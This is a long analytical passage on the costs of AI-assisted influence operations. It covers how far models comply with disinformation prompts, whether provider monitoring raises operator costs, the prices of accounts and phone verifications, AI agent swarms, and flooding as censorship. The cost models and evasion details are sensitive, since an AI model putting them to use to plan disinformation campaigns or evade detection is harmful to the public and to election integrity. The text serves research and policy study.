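Reviewing each draft costs 8.8 cents in wages. If 75% of drafts are usable, review is worth the cost when the average bad post would do more than 35 cents of damage. That threshold rises to $1.76 if 95% of drafts are usable, and to $8.80 if 99% are.

For flooding, *h* is usually close to zero. A clumsy or irrelevant comment still takes up space under a hashtag, and the account that posted it may have been disposable. The comment might even achieve some of what a good one would, which is why Musser thought full automation could suit operations meant to distract.

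An operation loses more when the exposed account is a persona built to persuade people. If an employee earning $5.47 an hour has spent 20 hours building the persona, that is $109 of work. If one bad post in fifty exposes it, each bad post costs about $2.19 on average, before counting any damage to the operation's other accounts. Human review is then worthwhile if 95% of the model's posts are usable, but not if 99% are. Operations that flood can therefore drop human review first, and those that persuade may follow as models become more reliable.

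The calculation treats each draft as either usable or not, but a reviewer can also choose the best of several usable drafts. That choice matters little when the goal is volume, but it may matter a lot when the goal is persuasion. In *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, a survey experiment with GPT-3, the articles became more persuasive when people edited the prompts, selected the outputs, or did both.

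Some operators stopped reading their drafts early on. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message in April 2023, which anyone reading the drafts would have caught. Such a post would expose an account posing as a concerned local mother as fake, but little is lost if the account is one of several thousand repeating a slogan.

Human review limits how many comments an operation can post. The Social Design Agency claimed 33.9 million comments in four months. At the speed and usable rate in the first example, reviewing machine drafts for that many comments would have taken about 370 people, compared with 1,400 to write them. The firm's eight commentators could have approved around 6,000 comments a day, about 2% of what it claimed. Generating all the comments without review would cost about $5,000 at Luna's price. Whether or not the firm used a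 language model, an operation of that size cannot have people check every comment.

### How usable the text is

The usable rate is the least certain number in the formula. It depends on whether models produce propaganda when asked and whether readers take the result for human writing. The most direct test of both is *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). It covers 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, all of which are now old.

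To test compliance, they wrote 2,200 prompts for an imaginary British operation. Half concerned false voting information in particular towns, such as a changed polling date, and half concerned invented stories about members of Parliament. The prompts covered four kinds of text: the opening of a news article, profiles for fake accounts, posts reacting to the news, and replies agreeing with the posts.

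The researchers didn't try to get around refusals, yet only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any category. Overall, the models explicitly refused 12.4% of prompts about politicians and 6.8% about voting, although the oldest models often produced incoherent text instead. The models that refused were more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one, and they also tended to refuse harmless questions about elections.

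Many of the prompts looked innocent when read alone. A request for the profile of a right-wing resident of a given town could come from a novelist. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies look for patterns of misuse across many requests, and do not claim that models should refuse all requests like these. Results from such prompts are weak evidence of how a newer model would respond to a user who openly describes a covert campaign. ChatGPT, for example, refused to plan the covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

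In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell machine text from human text. For each of the four kinds of text, each participant saw 15 items by one model and 15 by people. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the machine's items as human. The share was highest for Llama 3, an open-weight model, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. On average, participants labelled both models' items as human more often than the human-written items shown beside them.

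The comparison with human-written items matters because a score above 50% could simply mean that participants tended to answer "human". That tendency cannot explain why they gave that answer more often for the two models' texts than for people's. The human texts, however, came from another research team rather than from experienced propagandists or ordinary voters. Participants were also looking for machine text, which people scrolling through a feed usually are not, so the test may overstate how often readers would notice it.

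The models did worst on a false date for local elections in London, where they averaged 44%, compared with 53% and 48% on the two sets of stories about a politician. Local detail was still a weakness, though Llama 3 did well even there. Model size mattered less, since small open-weight models, including Mistral and Phi-2, scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some of these small models can run on an ordinary personal computer.

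A post that passes as human can still be unusable if it misses the operator's point, includes an invented fact that readers can easily check, or argues for the wrong side. The study supports a high usable rate for short posts, but it did not measure that rate.

Williams and colleagues also compared costs. A Chinese writing service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost $4,500 a month. The same amount of text cost $0.30 with Gemini, or $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. But this compares finished human articles with unread machine drafts. If an employee paid $5.47 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each of the 300 articles, that adds $137 a month. The saving is still 97%, and nearly all of the remaining cost is wages.

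### What monitoring can cost an operator

Musser modelled a provider's monitoring as a chance λ of detection for each draft and a penalty *P* for each detection, which he took to be between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, or $6.84 on average. The expected cost of a post becomes:

(*w/(αL)* + *IC* + *Pλ*) / *p*

A 1% chance of detection adds almost seven cents to the cost of each draft. In the first example, that raises the cost of a post from 13 cents to 22 and cuts the saving from 70% to 50%. At a 3.4% chance, the saving disappears. Musser's average for this break-even chance, at the same usable rate, was 4%, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. When the chance of detection was below about 0.1%, monitoring made almost no difference.

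All of this assumes the operator's only alternative to the monitored model is writing by hand. If a slightly worse open-weight model is available, an operator who finds the monitored one too troublesome will switch, so monitoring can add no more to the operator's costs than the extra cost of using the open-weight model. Musser found that if the open-weight model was 90% as reliable as the monitored one, and both produced usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

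He also gives a figure of $740,000 for two models with usable rates of 0.75 and 0.70, but this does not follow from his formula. With average inputs, the monitored model costs 13.1 cents a post and the open one 14.0, a difference of about $93,000 over ten million posts, which is the figure an analyst should use.

Open-weight models have set-up costs. Musser assumed that an operator could adapt one for $600 to match a monitored model's usable rate of 0.85. If monitoring caught one draft in a thousand, the adapted model became cheaper after about 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million, to raise the usable rate from 0.85 to 1, paid off only after about 410 million posts. That is close to the 448 million comments a year that King and colleagues attribute to the Chinese government, and Musser points out that many separate officials write those. He concluded that even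 governments had little reason to train their own models for propaganda.

The argument that monitoring deters operators by raising their costs has weakened since then. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value across most of the low and middle price range in Gundlach and colleagues' data, although closed models still had the highest scores. Open models seemed to trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year. That gap matters for difficult research or programming, but probably very little for a 40-token comment. If the usable rates were 0.95 for a monitored model and 0.93 for an open one, monitoring would cost an operator at most about $20,000 over ten million posts.

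Real operators do not always choose the cheapest option. Musser suggests that an agency that rewards its departments for their size might prefer to keep its writers. He also suggests that many operators will settle for whatever is easy to use, and a ready-made service is easier than a model they have to install and maintain. That convenience may help explain why operators keep appearing in OpenAI's reports despite having alternatives. Monitoring still exposes some of them, even if it can't make their text expensive.

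### The objection that writing was already cheap

Some AI researchers argue that cheaper writing matters little because propaganda was already cheap. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser's summary of his paper for policymakers, reports their view that the threat is overhyped and that models might not save money at all. The best evidence for this view is copypasta, the reposting of identical text. A 44-cent post copied 200 times costs 0.22 cents a copy, and no model in 2023 could produce a reviewed post for close to that price.

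When a model charged one cent per text, copying a text was cheaper than generating new versions if an operator could use it more than 44 times, even if nobody reviewed the model's output. At Luna's price, the operator would have to post the same text about 3,000 times before copying became cheaper. Whether to copy or generate now depends almost entirely on how much varied wording is worth to the operator.

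Musser replies that a model's varied text is harder to trace than copied and pasted posts and avoids the clumsy translations that have exposed many foreign operators. His formula leaves out both benefits because it counts only costs. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that readers easily notice copied posts, or posts with a few words swapped by simple rules, once they see several together.

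Machine text can also be repetitive. In the London experiment, the more similar a model's texts were to one another, the less often participants tended to take them for human (a correlation of −0.65). This is a particular problem for flooding, because the same readers see many posts from the same source. The researchers asked most models for 15 variations at once with a single simple prompt, so an operator could probably get more variety. But posts with different wording may still seem to come from the same person, and investigators can also trace a network through its accounts and the timing of its posts.

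The objection is stronger when applied to an operation's whole budget. Pay for the Internet Research Agency's American project was only about 4% of the monthly budget, by the rough estimate in the previous section. Even if everyone on the project had been a writer, saving 70% of their pay would have freed less than 3% of the budget.

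## The cost of accounts and audiences

The Rybar batch from the first section, part of an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, comes close to a natural experiment on how audience size affects views. Six X accounts posted tweets generated from a single prompt. The tweets' views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on one with over 600,000 followers.

Follower counts explain most of the difference in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one. It got one view for every four followers, while the smaller one got one for every fifteen. The remaining 3.6-fold gap could come from the wording, the time of day, X's ranking of posts, or fake followers.

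A single batch of tweets is not enough to separate these causes. The operator did not assign the tweets at random and may have given the best one to the biggest account. OpenAI also could not confirm how the text reached the six accounts, which sometimes posted other material. Their owners might work for Rybar, take its money or simply agree with it, and the price of using the large account is unknown. View counts can also include fake views. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, found that €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X in late 2025. That is about as many views as the most-viewed Fish Food tweet received, though nothing suggests that Rybar bought any.

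### Cost per view

Suppose a post costs *g* to generate, an account costs *A* and makes *n* posts before the platform removes it, and each post gets *v* views. Then:

cost per view = (*g* + *A*/*n*) / *v*

The previous section gives three values for *g*: 44 cents for a human writer (Musser's average), 11.8 cents for a model's draft that a person reviews, and 0.015 cents for a draft that nobody reads.

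A new account is cheap. Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, the global average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another.

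Ready-made accounts can cost even less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices of 1.3 euro cents for an X account, 8.6 for a Facebook account and 71.5 for a VKontakte account.

Accounts that already have followers cost more. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 account listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024 for *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*.

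| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 |
| X | $17 | 3,077 |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 |

The two medians come from different sets of accounts, because only 40% of the listings gave a follower count. The listed prices are also asking prices, and many of the followers may be fake. Among the TikTok accounts whose profiles Beluri and colleagues could see, the median account had one follower.

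The next table applies the formula to three accounts on X. Each posts 20 times a day, the rate set in one operation's written instructions, and lasts three days, which makes 60 posts. Three days is a harsh assumption, though the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days. The new account gets two views a post, an assumption based on the single-digit views of that campaign's YouTube videos. The second account is the median one for X, and it gets views at the rate of the smallest Fish Food account. The third has the audience of the largest Fish Food account. Its price of $20,000 is a guess based on the 345 listings above that price that Beluri and colleagues found across all platforms.

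| Account | Price | Views per post | Cents per view, human writer | Cents per view, reviewed draft | Cents per view, unread draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $0.10 | 2 | 22 | 6.0 | 0.09 |
| 3,077 followers | $17 | 212 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 600,000 followers | $20,000 | 150,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The largest account makes up more than 99% of the cost whether a person or a language model writes the post, so using a model saves almost nothing. For the middle account, text makes up 61% of the cost when a person writes the post, but the account makes up 71% when a person only reviews a model's draft. For the new account, text makes up most of the cost as long as people write or review the posts.

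Views per post matter more than either cost. With human writers, a view of a new account's post costs a hundred times as much as a view of a post from the largest account, even though the largest account costs 200,000 times as much to buy. Machine text posted without human review removes that disadvantage, at least in theory. At two views per post, an operator could match the views of the best Fish Food tweet with 75,000 posts from 1,250 new accounts, for about $136. But that sum leaves out equipment, internet connections and staff, and the views may come from the operation's own accounts. In the Takaichi campaign, the tweets that OpenAI found typically had no likes, replies or reposts.

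Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake accounts that were ready to run advertisements and used them to promote harmless AI-generated posts. For €130 they got 206,234 views, or about 0.07 US cents each, which is less than any figure in the table. But the posts got only 200 likes, about one for every thousand views, so the money mostly bought brief exposure. The Social Design Agency's Facebook advertisements cost about $2.75 per click, several thousand times the price of a view here.

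### Paying for credibility

Some operators pay far more than an advertiser would to reach the same number of people. The best evidence comes from the leaked files of the Company, a Russian network that associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin once ran and Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service now supervises. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) reports that the Company budgeted nearly $7.3 million for the first ten months of 2024. Placing articles often cost more than $300,000 a month, about two-fifths of its average monthly budget.

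The files record payments of up to $600 for an article in Benin and $10,000 for one on Libya. *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a promising country for influence operations* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the Company placed nearly 650 articles in 35 French-language outlets in West Africa between June and October 2024, for $250 to $700 each. One campaign cost $39,800, or about $631 an article. Social media influencers cost slightly less. The newsletter Africa Confidential found payments of $200 or $300 a story in an earlier leak from the Wagner group, Prigozhin's mercenary company.

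At $631, an article would need more than 800,000 views to match the advertising price above, and few regional news sites could deliver that many. If the operator also pays $15 for the text, as a Chinese writing service charged, the article costs $646. Using a free model instead would cut that by only about 2%.

These prices may overstate what the outlets received. The Company's documents record payments of up to $3,100 for a single article in Argentina, where journalists typically earn less than $700 a month. People in the Argentine media told the investigative network Forbidden Stories that such sums would be highly unusual even at established outlets. Intermediaries may have kept much of the money, or someone may have inflated the figures. Peruchon and Layan also warn that the Company's staff exaggerated their successes and played down their failures, so the files are better evidence of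 its spending than of its results.

No Bell, an operation described in OpenAI's February 2026 report and probably run from Russia, did much better with articles placed in news outlets than with its own Facebook pages. It published articles about African politics under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg. His byline still appeared on 53 articles, some of them in established African news outlets. The same ChatGPT user also wrote for Facebook pages posing as African news outlets. One page had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none.

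The other operation, Trolling Stone, defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev after his arrest in Argentina. The instruction to post 20 times a day came from this operation, whose own Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. After *Rolling Stone Argentina* published a critical profile of Rudnev, a Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit a rebuttal, and several news sites published it the next day. The operation's fake accounts then linked to the rebuttal in comments attacking the magazine. The published article gave those accounts something to cite other than their own posts.

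OpenAI could not establish how the Argentine sites came to accept the material, so neither operation proves that outlets were paid. Some outlets may not need payment. Euromaidan Press notes that intermediaries gave certain West African outlets finished articles for free. Free articles are themselves an inducement to a newsroom short of staff, so in such cases cheap text makes distribution cheaper.

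Operators can also invent their own authority. The International Burke Institute, the fake research body in OpenAI's August 2026 report, filled its website mostly with stolen scholarship. One copied article on migration governance carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operators had ChatGPT and could have generated the articles for pennies, so the cost of writing can't explain the theft. They probably copied real scholarship because it already looked like serious research.

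This did not attract a large audience. The institute's official accounts had few subscribers. Telegram channels linked to the operation did better, generally having 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI argues that the institute matters mainly as an asset the operators could have scaled up later, but its report offers no evidence that they would have succeeded.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added two similar cases, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a fake think tank. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the Russian operators planted fabricated stories in real Latin American media and impersonated government officials. They used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors. The operators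 in these five cases had access to almost free text and still put effort into borrowing or inventing reputations. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so they can't show how common this approach is.

### Whether AI agents make accounts cheap too

Much of the cost of a good account is the labour of running it, and software may soon do most of that work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates other software and completes tasks by itself. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of such agents. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms.

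In terms of the formula, their argument affects every part of an account's cost:

- **Building the account (*A*):** one operator could run thousands of personas, each active around the clock.
- **Survival (*n*):** varied wording and irregular posting times could defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
- **Views (*v*):** agents could find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and repeat whatever works.

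The first claim is plausible. By the previous section's estimate, a persona that took 20 hours to build cost $109 in human labour. An agent that read ten million tokens of other people's posts and wrote a million of its own would cost $3.20 at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices. The token counts are guesses, but even ten times as many tokens would cost $32, less than a third as much as the human labour.

Researchers have also automated opening accounts and publishing posts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that opened accounts on four platforms, although Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately. A second system wrote posts, made images and videos, and published them on all seven platforms in the study without further human help. The researchers did not measure whether either system would attract a real audience.

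The first reports of agents in real campaigns came in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The story relies on security researchers and unnamed American officials, who said that the agents had handled every stage of a campaign. Frenkel, Tan and Volz also call the campaigns crude. Their story is good evidence that agents can open and run accounts, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone read the posts.

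A month later the lead author of the *Science* paper took a cautious view. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study focused on Mali and Ethiopia, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They divide automation into four levels:

1. People use models to write, translate or vary messages.
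2. People direct a set of accounts with distinct, coordinated personas.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work among themselves.

The September campaigns were more autonomous than the first two levels, because agents opened the accounts and coordinated the messages. The published details do not show whether the agents also learned from the responses, which would put the campaigns at the third level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues add that the low cost of generating text on local machines does not establish the cost of a whole campaign. They expect combinations of people and AI to come first, because local operators, influencers and journalists supply the trust and cultural knowledge that a model lacks.

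*The Chicken Littles of Silicon Valley* (Security Boulevard, 2026), a critique of the swarm warning, makes a similar point more bluntly. It accepts that AI will amplify disinformation but objects to treating amplification as if it made people irrelevant. It argues mostly from history and offers little evidence about influence operations. Renée DiResta, who helped write the 2023 forecast, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether those campaigns change public opinion remains an open question.

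The Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016 went mostly to committed Republicans. With cheaper labour, the agency would have sent the same people more posts, unless AI agents could also have attracted followers who did not already agree. This weakens the example in the *Science* paper, where Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the agency's lack of measurable effect as a sign of the limits of human labour, which AI could help overcome.

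Agents might avoid that problem by reaching other people's audiences. In an analysis contributed to the NATO study, Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, found that newer fake accounts post less on their own pages and more beneath the posts of journalists, politicians and influencers. Of 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% to be fake. If people read such comments, an operator gains views without buying or building a following. Cyabra did not report how many people saw the comments, and each one competes with the others under the same post.

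That competition limits agents in general. Agents increase the number of accounts, but the time people spend reading stays roughly the same, so the average account should get fewer views as more operators use agents. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues foresee that if feeds fill with machine-written posts, readers and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Cheap agents would then make established accounts and real news outlets more valuable, and presumably more expensive to buy or rent.

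### Identity checks and removals

Platforms and governments can raise an operator's costs by making accounts harder to open or by removing them sooner. According to the verification index, verifying an account over the year to July 2025 cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The University of Cambridge attributes the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

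If the new X account in the earlier table cost $4.93 instead of ten cents, each view of its unread posts would cost 4.1 cents instead of 0.09. The same $4.93 would add less than 5% to the cost of a persona that took $109 of labour to build. Identity checks therefore raise costs most for operators who need many short-lived accounts. They would matter more to persuaders if agents built the personas, because the account would then cost more than the $3.20 an agent might spend on building one.

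National rules are easy to get around on platforms where nobody can see an account's phone number. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another. On Telegram and WhatsApp, the number can reveal the country, so an operator needs local numbers. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the extra demand, although they can't identify the buyers from prices. When Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian verifications but kept selling those for other countries.

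Stricter checks also burden other users. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Operators can still get around the checks by hijacking accounts that have already passed them.

Account removals have become much more common. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments and other engagement in late 2025, platforms had, within five weeks, removed an average of 50% of the accounts that delivered it, up from 13% in their 2024 test. The 2025 rate varied widely, from 96% on VKontakte and 82% on X to 4% on TikTok. If an account's risk of removal is constant from week to week, these averages imply that its expected life fell from about 36 weeks to seven, which makes the account cost of each post five times as high.

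For a ten-cent account that posts 20 times a day, the cost per post rises only to about a hundredth of a cent. For a $20,000 account, it would rise from about $4 to $20. Removals therefore do the most damage to operators who have paid for an audience, while those using disposable accounts can carry on at little extra cost. The calculation probably overstates the risk to large accounts, because the accounts in the study existed to sell engagement, and platforms may treat accounts with real followings differently. Removing an account also does not always remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts in the test, but 70% of the fake engagement was still there after four weeks.

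## Flooding a discussion as a form of censorship

Enough accounts together can bury other people's posts, even if each account is too small to persuade anybody. Critics can still speak, but many readers never see the criticism.

### Attention as the point of control

American law on free speech took shape in the 1920s, after a wartime government jailed its critics. The legal scholar Tim Wu (2018) argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* that the judges of that period assumed three things: few people would speak publicly, listeners had time to hear them, and the main threat was a state that punished speakers. Publishing online now costs almost nothing, and platforms make money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Speech has become so abundant that attention is scarce, as the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1971.

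A censor can therefore target listeners instead of speakers. Arresting a critic may even help the critic by attracting the attention that most speakers lack. Wu compares this to the "Streisand effect", named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawyer's attempt to suppress aerial photographs of her seaside property prompted hundreds of thousands of downloads. Burying a critic's posts under others carries less of this risk because there is no arrest to report.

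Wu says that flooding can be just as effective as traditional censorship. His main evidence is the study of fabricated Chinese posts by King, Pan and Roberts, which did not measure any effect on readers. He also writes that as many as two million people are paid to post for the Communist Party. King and colleagues mention that number only as a long-standing suspicion, and they found no sign that the people who wrote the posts received extra pay. Wu gives a good reason to expect flooding to work, but little evidence of how well it works.

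### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who worked on that study, has developed the fullest theory of flooding. *Censored* (Roberts 2018) treats censorship as a tax on information that takes people's time and money and inconveniences them. It divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Most people have little reason to spend time on politics, so even a small tax can discourage them from seeking political information.

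Censorship by fear means threatening people who publish or read forbidden material. It works only if they know what the censor forbids, and that knowledge can make them curious or angry. *Censored* compares similar social media users and reports that those who had lost a post to the censors were more likely to keep writing about the same subject and to complain about censorship. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, explain that a sudden block gives people a reason to learn how to evade censorship. After China blocked Instagram, many users downloaded software to get around the block. Roberts told Sarah Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that the software also let them reach Twitter, YouTube and Wikipedia.

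Friction makes information slower or harder to reach without an announced ban. In 2010 China began slowing Google's services after the company stopped censoring its search results there. In her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, Roberts (2014) notes that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users she interviewed had moved to Chinese services, and many did not know that the government had caused the delays.

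Flooding makes other information easier to find than the unwelcome story. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Henry Farrell that internet users are mostly impatient, so making some information slightly easier to reach can greatly change what they read. Her dissertation gives the example of a local government that wanted to build a controversial chemical plant. Officials gave newspapers scientific studies that favoured the plant, hired experts to defend it in online forums, and posted there themselves.

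Friction and flooding also leave complaints online, where the central government can learn from them. But both methods work poorly when other people can gather the information that officials want to hide. Chinese officials published flattering figures on air pollution, but residents could see the smog and other groups began to publish their own measurements. A faction may also leak what its rival wants to hide. In a crisis, people search harder because their safety may depend on it, so friction alone is not enough. This is one reason for a government to add flooding.

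A foreign operator using false accounts on someone else's platform should not expect the results that Roberts describes, because it lacks two powers that Chinese propaganda officials have. They can give orders to newspapers that already have readers, and they can delete posts as well as bury them.

### Cheap talk and congestion

Cheap talk ordinarily means speech that costs little to produce, but game theorists use the term for messages that cost the sender nothing and that the listener can't check. They study whether the listener should believe such messages. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener doesn't know the number but has to choose an action, and wants it to match the number. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, called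 the bias.

If the listener took every claim at face value, the sender would overstate the number, so precise claims are not credible. With a bias of 0.1, the sender can credibly communicate only whether the number is above or below 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

Messages in this model are already free, so cheaper text doesn't change its results, which depend on how far the sender and the listener want the same thing. In the model, one sender also has the listener's full attention, while flooding works by competing for attention.

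Economists study competition for readers' attention as a form of congestion. Suppose 10,000 people follow a hashtag and each reads 20 posts a day, chosen at random, for a total of 200,000 views. If the hashtag has 1,000 posts, each gets 200 views on average. If somebody adds 9,000 more, the average falls to 20. The person who adds a post considers the expense of writing it but not the views that everyone else loses, just as a driver who joins a busy road ignores the delay to other drivers.

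Lower posting costs make a hashtag more crowded. If a hashtag's *V* total views are split evenly among *N* posts, and each view is worth *a* to the sender, then each post is worth *aV/N*. People will keep posting until that value falls to the cost of a post, *c*, so *N* = *aV/c*. When the cost falls by 90%, the number of posts grows tenfold and each gets a tenth as many views as before.

In Timothy Van Zandt's model of information overload (2004), a higher price for sending messages can benefit both senders and receivers, because senders know what their messages contain and stop sending the less useful ones. In Simon Anderson and André de Palma's model of information congestion (2009), people examine fewer messages when the average message gets worse, so junk reduces total attention as well as each sender's share of it. If the 9,000 extra posts in the example above led readers to read ten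 posts a day instead of 20, a genuine post would get ten views, down from 200 before the extra posts appeared.

Most senders in a crowded channel want people to read their messages, so they gain less from each message as the channel fills and eventually stop. An operator trying to ruin a hashtag lacks this reason to stop, because the operator wants to crowd the channel.

### The Zhanggong emails

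The best evidence of what a government posts when it floods a discussion comes from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from its Internet Propaganda Office. People who had posted on the government's behalf sent copies to the office to claim credit. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails. More than 200 government agencies had written 99.3% of the posts, and the researchers found strong evidence that people, not software, had written them.

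King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of posts in the whole archive were "cheerleading", such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Among posts they examined by people whom other users had accused of working for the government, 65% were argumentative or taunting, so the public seems to have suspected the wrong people.

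To check whether officials had reported only their most cheerful posts, the researchers collected 167,977 posts from 498 accounts named in the emails on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Cheerleading made up 51% of these posts, a smaller share than among the reported posts, but only 6% were argumentative.

They then searched elsewhere for similar accounts, which they defined as those that had commented on or forwarded a post from a county government and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading and about 8% were argumentative or taunting. The researchers also asked account holders by private message whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected government posters said yes, compared with 57% of known ones and 19% of other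 users. Only 6.5% of people replied, but the similar answers from suspected and known posters are good evidence that the search found the right accounts.

The estimate of 448 million posts a year takes four steps:

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from the year that began in February 2013.
2. The emails named 202 of the 1,031 Zhanggong accounts that fit the two rules. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts for the district.
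3. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, so this is 0.531 posts per user. At that rate, Jiangxi's 20 million internet users imply 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million internet users gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying that by China's 618 million users gives 448 million.

The last two steps use different numbers of internet users for the same province. Using 0.531 throughout gives about 328 million. The starting figure also depends heavily on one burst of posts around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when Chinese families honour their dead. That burst accounted for more than 18,000 of the 30,215 posts. Zhanggong was part of an early Communist base area, so its officials may have had more to post about martyrs than officials elsewhere. The evidence supports only a rough total in the hundreds of millions.

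The bursts are the main reason to think that the posts were meant to distract. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district sent an email about the incident at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it had reported hundreds of new posts to its superiors, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi. King and colleagues infer that the government wants to stop discussions that could lead to protests, and that it changes the subject because arguing would keep those discussions going.

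This inference is less certain than King and colleagues' description of the posts. Six of the eight bursts they label coincided with holidays, political meetings or official campaigns, when a propaganda office would be busy anyway. They reply that officials expect protests at those times. Qingming, for instance, draws attention to the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The dates are consistent with both explanations. King and colleagues also accept that other agencies may write different material. Chinese police units have since harassed critics directly.

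### How many posts a flood needs

An operation's share of voice is the fraction of visible posts that come from it. If a discussion has *R* genuine posts and *F* false ones, all equally visible, the share is *s* = *F*/(*F* + *R*). Solving for *F* gives the number of false posts needed to reach a chosen share:

*F* = *sR*/(1 − *s*)

| Share of voice | False posts needed | Chance that ten random posts are all false |
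|---|---|---|
| 50% | *R* | 0.1% |
| 75% | 3*R* | 6% |
| 90% | 9*R* | 35% |
| 95% | 19*R* | 60% |
| 99% | 99*R* | 90% |

If an operator writes half the posts in a discussion, nearly everyone who reads ten posts will still see a genuine one. To keep most of these readers from seeing any genuine posts, the operator would have to write more than 93% of the discussion, or about 14 false posts for every genuine one.

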